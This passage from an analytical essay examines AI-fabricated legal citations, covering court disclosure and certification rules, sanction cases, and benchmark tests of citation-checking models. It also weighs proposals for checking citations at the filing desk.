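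*Wilson v. KIPP Texas, Inc.* (2025) shows how the disclosure rule can fail. Joy Wilson's lawyer asked ChatGPT to compare two job descriptions for her lawsuit against a former employer. He then put 11 statements fabricated by ChatGPT into Wilson's sworn declaration as quotations from her old job description, and did not disclose that he had used AI. The employer's lawyers discovered that the quotations were false by reading the real job description. Judge Ed Kinkeade ordered Wilson's lawyer to repay the cost of their reply and take two hours of training. The rule gave Kinkeade a second violation to punish, but it did not prevent the error or help anyone find it.

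A false disclosure is hard to detect because usually only the people who wrote the brief know whether they used generative AI. Some of them may not realize that they did, because the Texas definition seems broad enough to include tools that lawyers may not think of as generative AI, such as an AI answer above a list of search results or an editing tool that rewrites sentences.

An honest disclosure can still help the other side decide where to look. Several Delaware judges have required more detailed disclosures from particular litigants, mostly after suspected misuse. Ropes & Gray describes orders that require the litigant to name the tool, identify the passages it produced and confirm that a person reviewed them. The opponent then knows which citations to check first. The bare line "prepared using AI" will become less informative as more lawyers use AI, and readers will probably ignore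 it if nearly every brief carries it.

### Certifying that someone checked

A certificate adds a real step only if the lawyer opens the cases before signing. One standing order from the Northern District of Georgia (2025) requires anyone who used AI "in any capacity" to disclose which tool they used and certify, under penalty of perjury, that they independently reviewed the document for accuracy.

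Anyone who looks up an invented case can show that such a certificate was wrong, but a lawyer who signs without checking leaves no evidence if the citations happen to be real. Suppose lawyers certify 1,000 AI-drafted briefs and do not check 300 of them. If 17% of the unchecked briefs contain an invented citation, as in the earlier calculations, 51 will. If courts catch one in five of those 51, they will discover about 10 of the 300 false certificates and miss the other 290.

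A lawyer can also sign a certificate in good faith and be wrong. Starr accepted checks in traditional legal databases, but those databases now include AI tools that hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to research cited by UNC Law Library. The Louisiana lawyer who relied on such a tool could have signed Starr's certificate honestly.

Critics are right that certificates legally duplicate Rule 11, but repeating an instruction can still help if people forget the original. The greater danger is that lawyers will sign automatically, as staff in some hospitals came to tick the surgical checklist.

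### Restating the duty

Some courts only remind lawyers of duties they already have. These reminders require no new step or statement, so opponents and judges detect violations as before. The Eastern District of Texas had a local rule cautioning lawyers and people representing themselves that AI tools could produce errors of fact and law. The court later said it had seen "an increasing number of filings" with unverified AI-generated content. It planned a revised rule for December 2025, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. The caution evidently did not stop the problem from growing, although AI use was growing too.

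A rule that applies to all citations has an advantage over one that applies only to AI use. The K&L Gates lawyers in *Lacey* could have honestly said that they had used no AI, but Florida's rule would still have required them to vouch for the cases they cited.

### The English court's appeal to leaders

In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales considered two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent decisions in a claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done using AI. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist.

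The judges reviewed existing guidance from regulators and professional bodies and concluded that guidance alone was not enough. They called on regulators, managing partners and heads of chambers (the shared offices of barristers) to take practical measures, and warned that in future cases the court would ask whether these leaders had done so. Unlike most American certificates, this approach puts responsibility on people who can change how a whole office works.

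Lawyers in England have continued to cite nonexistent cases since then. The CPS did so in extradition proceedings that same month and relied on another nonexistent case the following April. Lee's list of British incidents has also kept growing, though more AI use and closer attention could explain much of that.

David Barniville, the president of Ireland's High Court, later issued his own warning in a practice direction that was published in August 2026 and took effect the next month, according to The Irish Times' *Lawyers could face sanctions including costs if AI leads to fake citations* (2026).

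### What lawyers say and what they do

The spread of written rules is the best evidence that publicity changed practice. Starr acted while the first stories about *Mata* were appearing, and Butler Snow warned all its lawyers in the month of the fine. By late 2025, Ropes & Gray's tracker of court orders had 190 entries that required disclosure or verification and 479 that suggested caution. Only five prohibited AI. (The number of courts with rules is smaller, because some entries concern a single litigant and at least one Delaware ruling appears twice.)

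According to Henderson, Charlotin found that hallucination cases worldwide had decreased in 2026 and credited greater awareness and better models. This is hard to reconcile with his own database, which by October held more decisions from 2026 than from all earlier years combined. He may have meant a recent decline that the yearly total doesn't show. Even then, better models could explain the decline without lawyers doing any more checking.

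Surveys can show how many lawyers use AI and how many firms have policies on it, but they are a poor way to find out who checks citations. The survey of summer associates that Hicks cites covered law students, not the lawyers who sign briefs. Failing to verify citations is a breach of duty, so many lawyers who don't check them would probably say that they do, much as British hospitals overstated their compliance with the vincristine protocols.

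A firm's answer about whether it has a policy is more believable, but it is weak evidence of what happens before a filing. Sullivan & Cromwell and Butler Snow could both have truthfully said that they had AI policies. Hours of attendance likewise don't show whether training works, and neither does the failure of one trained lawyer, such as Kathryn Williams in *Withers*.

### A study that could settle it

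Florida offers a natural experiment on whether disclosure and certificate requirements change what lawyers do. Before June 15, 2026, some of its judicial circuits required AI disclosures or certificates and others did not. After that date, they all had the same rule. Researchers could check every citation in random samples of briefs from both groups of circuits, filed before and after the change.

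If the local certificates worked, invented citations should have become less common in the circuits that adopted them, compared with circuits that had none. If the statewide rule works, the rate should have fallen after June in the circuits that previously had no requirement. Comparing the two groups at one moment would be misleading, because some circuits may have adopted certificates after receiving more bad filings than their neighbors.

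Detecting whether a rule reduces invented citations would require large samples. Suppose 2% of briefs contain an invented citation and a rule cuts this to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 briefs from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing changes over time in two groups would take roughly 5,400 briefs from each group in each period, or more than 21,000 in total.

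The Tenth Circuit's rule offers another chance to test whether certificates work in January 2027, because the Fifth Circuit has chosen not to have such a rule. Better models should affect briefs in both courts at about the same time, so a larger improvement in the Tenth Circuit would be some evidence that the certificate helped. A court could get a clearer answer by asking a random half of its filers to sign a certificate and checking the citations of both groups.

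## Can citation checks built into drafting and filing do better?

Rules and certificates work only if lawyers do the checking, but software can now do part of it for them. It is good at flagging citations to cases that don't exist, like those in *Mata*. It is less reliable at judging whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for. Most of these tools are optional, so a lawyer in a hurry can skip them.

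### How a checker works

A checker first has to find the citations in a brief. Most follow a format that software can recognize, but lawyers shorten a citation after its first use. A brief in Liu and colleagues' study cites "130 S. Ct. at 608-09", meaning pages 608 and 609 of a decision that begins on page 599. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, first looked for a decision beginning on page 608 and found nothing.

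Next, the checker looks up each citation in a database. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, has a free page that looks up one citation at a time. It also has a service for developers that can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations, according to Hicks. But a case can be real even if the lookup fails. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 (about 10%) of the 27,949 citations that Liu and colleagues took from federal appeals briefs. Most of the unmatched citations used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering.

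If the lookup succeeds, the checker compares the case names. This would have exposed *Varghese*, whose citation belonged to an unrelated decision. But a brief may abbreviate a real case's name, citing "FOP Lodge No. 89" where the database has "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89". A strict comparison flags legitimate abbreviations, while a looser one could accept "Bowers v. Hardy" as a match for *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

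Checking a quotation takes the full text of the decision, not just its name. Lawyers may also properly alter a quotation, using brackets and ellipses to mark changes and omissions, so the checker can't require an exact match. Another problem is that free copies of decisions often lack page numbers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 19.9% of the decisions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

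The hardest step is judging whether the case supports the claim. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A federal rule does give 30 days in ordinary civil cases, so an answer citing it would pass every earlier step. But the next paragraph of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A checker therefore has to know who the parties are, as well as whether the law is still in force and whether the source is binding. It must also allow good-faith arguments that a court should extend an old decision to a new situation.

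Without this last step, a checker would have missed the false description of *Perconti* in Rollo's corrected *Leiske* brief, which no longer had quotation marks.

Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a free program that extracts a document's citations and checks whether they are real and whether they support the text. It takes about eight minutes per document. The team tested it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, but the announcement gives no figure for how many it caught.

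### How well AI models find bad citations

Liu and colleagues created a test called LePhantomCite to measure this. It has 1,300 short excerpts, of which 1,000 come from appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted errors in half of the brief excerpts. The other 300 are language models' descriptions of what a real case decided, and only 42 of them are correct. In total, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contain an error.

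They ran the models on 390 of the excerpts. Each model could search CourtListener and the web, open decisions and read them, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. The researchers reported three measures:

- **Recall** is the share of the errors that the model found.
- **Precision** is the share of the model's flags that pointed to a real error.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

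With search tools, GPT-5 found 265 of 314 errors, a recall of 84.4%. It also raised roughly 385 false alarms, so about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Its precision was 40.8% and its F1 score 55.0%. Without the search tools, it found only 58.2% of the errors.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model, raised far fewer false alarms. Its precision was 76.1% and its F1 score was 68.8%, the best in the study, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. A clerk screening hundreds of briefs might prefer Claude Code, but a lawyer about to sign one might still prefer GPT-5, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed error can lead to a sanction.

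| Type of error | Share found by GPT-5 | Share found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented case | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |

(The 3.6% looks like a misprint, but 36% would not fit Claude Code's overall recall.)

The fake citations that the researchers planted were easier to spot than many that chatbots invent, because they referred to series of law reports that don't exist. A chatbot can also invent a case in a real series, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*. But looking up such a citation will often lead to a different case, and GPT-5 also caught every case name that didn't match its citation.

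Wrong page numbers are mostly an access problem and rarely mislead a judge. Misrepresented cases are more serious, and GPT-5 missed about one in six of them.

False alarms would be a bigger nuisance in practice than the precision figures suggest, because about a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error, while the share in most real briefs is far lower. For a brief with 49 good citations and one invented one, the test results imply about 18 false alarms from GPT-5 and about three from Claude Code. After dismissing so many false alarms, a lawyer may well dismiss the warning about the invented citation too.

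Many false alarms came from gaps in the free database, CourtListener, which could not match 132 of the genuine citations in the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code flagged 10.9%. The better models looked for the case elsewhere, for example in a later decision that cited it.

Real briefs are also much longer than the excerpts. Half of the excerpts had no more than two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. Even so, GPT-5 used up its 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, often because it repeated a search that had already failed. Newer models have since come out and may do better.

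As an unplanned benefit, the checkers found 17 small mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

### What happens when the right case is missing

A checker should also be able to report that none of the available cases supports a claim. In Demir's multiple-choice test, even the best ordinary language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, picked a wrong description 38% of the time when the right one was not among the options.

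Demir also tested Jev, released in September 2026 as the first decision model, a new kind of AI that gives a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Jev made the same mistake only 30% of the time. But it was often too cautious, answering "none of these" for 26% of the passages where the right answer was on the list, compared with 4% for Gemini.

Demir then paired Gemini with a decision model from Perplexity and accepted an answer only when both agreed. A person would review the rest.

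| Result | Gemini alone | Gemini and the decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong citation accepted | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Sent to a person although the right answer was listed | 3.0% | 12.7% |

The pair halved wrong citations for about 1% more money, but it quadrupled unnecessary reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Demir scores each system as *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews, where *k* is the number of unnecessary reviews that are as bad as one wrong citation. Lower scores are better. If *k* is 1, Gemini alone does slightly better, at 21.4 against 22.1. If *k* is 5, the pair does much better, at 59.7 against 95.0.

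Nobody has measured *k* for legal work, but a sanction is far worse for a lawyer than a lookup, so *k* is probably well above 5 for most of them. When Demir set *k* at 10, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sent more than half the items to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. A lawyer who wants an error rate that low would still have to do much of the reading.

The error rates for real briefs will differ, but the finding that two models catch more together than one alone seems more likely to carry over.

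### Paid databases and legal AI products

A checker needs access to a decision to compare a brief with it. US court decisions are in the public domain, but there is no complete free collection. Liu and colleagues note that the federal courts' system charges by the page and that commercial databases routinely bill up to $100 per search. The lack of free access is hardest on people without lawyers. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and a tribunal there said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

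Commercial checkers partly get around the gaps. Clearbrief, which sells software for writing briefs, matches Westlaw's citation numbers to cases in other databases, according to LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). If it still can't display a case, the lawyer can upload a copy.

Paying for a legal product doesn't guarantee accuracy. The hallucination rates of 17% to 33% mentioned earlier come from a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues. According to Demir, they tested commercial legal research tools that look up sources before answering, including some marketed as free of hallucinations. The companies have since changed these products, so the rates may now be lower. But in October 2026 a federal court in New York was still dealing with filings whose author had taken legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

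Those rates apply to AI tools that answer research questions, not to an ordinary search for a case by its citation. The Louisiana lawyer who said she had verified her cases with an AI-assisted Westlaw tool may have missed this difference. Ordinary databases also make mistakes. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same citation. A lawyer who saw the link but didn't open it could conclude that the fake case was real.

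### Will lawyers stop reading?

BriefCatch, another seller of legal writing software, has a checker called RealityCheck that labels each citation green for verified, yellow for caution or red for incorrect. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026) explains that RealityCheck first looks up the citation without AI, then uses AI to assess the quotation and whether the case supports the claim. A lawyer who sees only green labels may reasonably wonder why they should still read the cases.

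Research on automation bias suggests that many lawyers would stop reading the cases if they had a checker, though that research studied other machines, not citation checkers. The harm would depend on what the lawyer did before. A careful lawyer who reads every case might miss 5% of misrepresented ones. If she stops reading and relies on a checker as good as GPT-5, she will miss 17%. If she reads the cases and also uses the checker, she might miss less than 1% (0.05 × 0.17), provided that she and the checker miss different things. For a lawyer who never read the cases, the checker is a large improvement.

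More accurate labels could help. A lookup proves only that a case exists, so "case found" would be better than "verified". Free Law Project takes roughly this approach. Its lookup page sends users to the case itself and leaves them to judge whether it supports the point it is cited for.

### Where to put the check

Citations can be checked at several points between the first draft and the judge's ruling. Few of the legal designs block errors outright, as the spinal connector does by not fitting ordinary syringes.

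| Where | Example | What happens to a bad citation | Forcing function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool | BriefCatch RealityCheck | The writer sees a warning | No, the writer can ignore it |
| Law firm, before signing | Clearbrief's report | The partner sees a problem in the report | Only if the firm refuses to file without a clean report |
| Court filing system, screening | eCourtDate's AI Detection | A person reviews the flag | No |
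| Court filing system, blocking | A proposed "authentication folder" | The system rejects the brief | Yes, but only for missing cases |
| Opponent | A search on Westlaw | The opponent tells the judge | No, the brief is already on file |

A check in the drafting tool finds errors when they are easiest to fix. Free Law Project also offers a connector that lets several AI assistants look up real cases in CourtListener while they write. But an early check doesn't catch errors added later, such as the false citation that a chatbot edit added to Topaz's commentary.

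A check just before signing covers the final text and reaches the person legally responsible for it. Clearbrief's report is meant to give partners a record of what someone checked. That could have helped LoDuca or Lunsford, who approved briefs without knowing where the cases came from. But the citation checkers in the ABA Journal's survey come as features of ordinary subscriptions, and they don't help lawyers who don't open them. A firm could enforce the check by telling the staff who submit its briefs to send back any brief without a report.

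### Refusing a brief at the filing desk

A court's electronic filing system is the one place that nearly every lawyer's brief must pass through, along with many from people without lawyers. eCourtDate's *AI Detection*, a product for courts, compares citations with real sources as filings arrive and queues anything questionable for a person to review. The company stresses that the software decides nothing automatically. That protects innocent filers, but the court has to review the flags.

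National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* proposes a stricter system in which lawyers would have to submit a copy of every case they cite in an "authentication folder." The filing system would compare the folder with the brief and reject the brief if any case was missing. This would automate the enforcement of Judge Wingate's printout rule.

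Requiring lawyers to submit a copy of each case they cite would not by itself keep out invented cases. The article argues that it would, because an invented case has no text to submit, but the lawyers in *Mata* answered Castel's order for copies with excerpts from ChatGPT. The system would need to compare each copy with an independent database, or a clerk would have to look at it. Still, faking an entire decision takes effort, and a lawyer who does it can hardly blame carelessness.

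Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who has led a law firm's AI practice, proposed a lighter version in the National Law Review in December 2025. His "Hyperlink Rule" would require every cited case, statute and regulation to link to a reputable database or official website. Roberts argues that a lawyer who has to find the link will discover that an invented case has none. Charlotin supports the idea, partly because some AI platforms don't provide links by default.

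Tyler Maulsby, an ethics lawyer who represented Schwartz, doubts that requiring hyperlinks would work because AI can also invent web addresses, according to eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks to Curb Fake AI Legal Cases* (2026). Most leading legal AI tools already supply links, and lawyers who use them have still cited fake cases because they didn't click. The rule would also exempt people without lawyers, who account for most of the recorded US cases. Unless the filing system tested each link and rejected the brief when one failed, the rule would still depend on lawyers remembering to follow it.

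Blocking can also harm honest filers. If a court rejected every brief with a citation that CourtListener couldn't match, and 10% of genuine citations have no match, a brief with 20 genuine citations would have an 88% chance of rejection (1 − 0.9²⁰). A lawyer filing just before midnight could miss a deadline because of a gap in the database.

A workable system could ask for copies only of the cases it can't match, so a clerk would look at about two documents for a brief with 20 genuine citations. It could also record the brief as filed on time and give the filer a day to supply the copies. This would stop most invented cases, including those from people without lawyers, but it would do little about briefs that misrepresent real cases. Blocking briefs for misrepresentation would be a mistake at present, because AI models raise too many false alarms and lawyers often disagree in good faith about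 what a case means.

It is unclear whether any court had made an automated check compulsory by late 2026. In March, eDiscovery Today repeated a claim that Illinois would be the first to adopt the hyperlink rule, but Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* described the proposal as not formally implemented. It is also unknown how a compulsory check would affect legal filings. The nearest working example is the reference check that the ICLR conference ran on every submission, which suggests that a compulsory check is practical for about 20,000 documents. However, courts handle far more documents and can't reject a claim as freely as a conference rejects a paper.

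Courts could run the same lookup on their own orders before putting them on the docket. The lookup would probably have flagged the nonexistent *Cousins* case in Wingate's replacement order and the fake decisions in *Shahid* and *Payne*, though not the invented plaintiffs in Wingate's first order.

Checks by opponents come too late to keep a bad citation out of the record, but cheap software could make them much more common, which would give lawyers more reason to check their own briefs. In the earlier example, a solo lawyer using the better model had an expected loss of $440, less than the $1,000 cost of a full check. If opponents and courts caught four in five bad briefs instead of one in five, the expected loss would rise to $1,760 without any increase in fines, and a full check would cost less than the expected loss.
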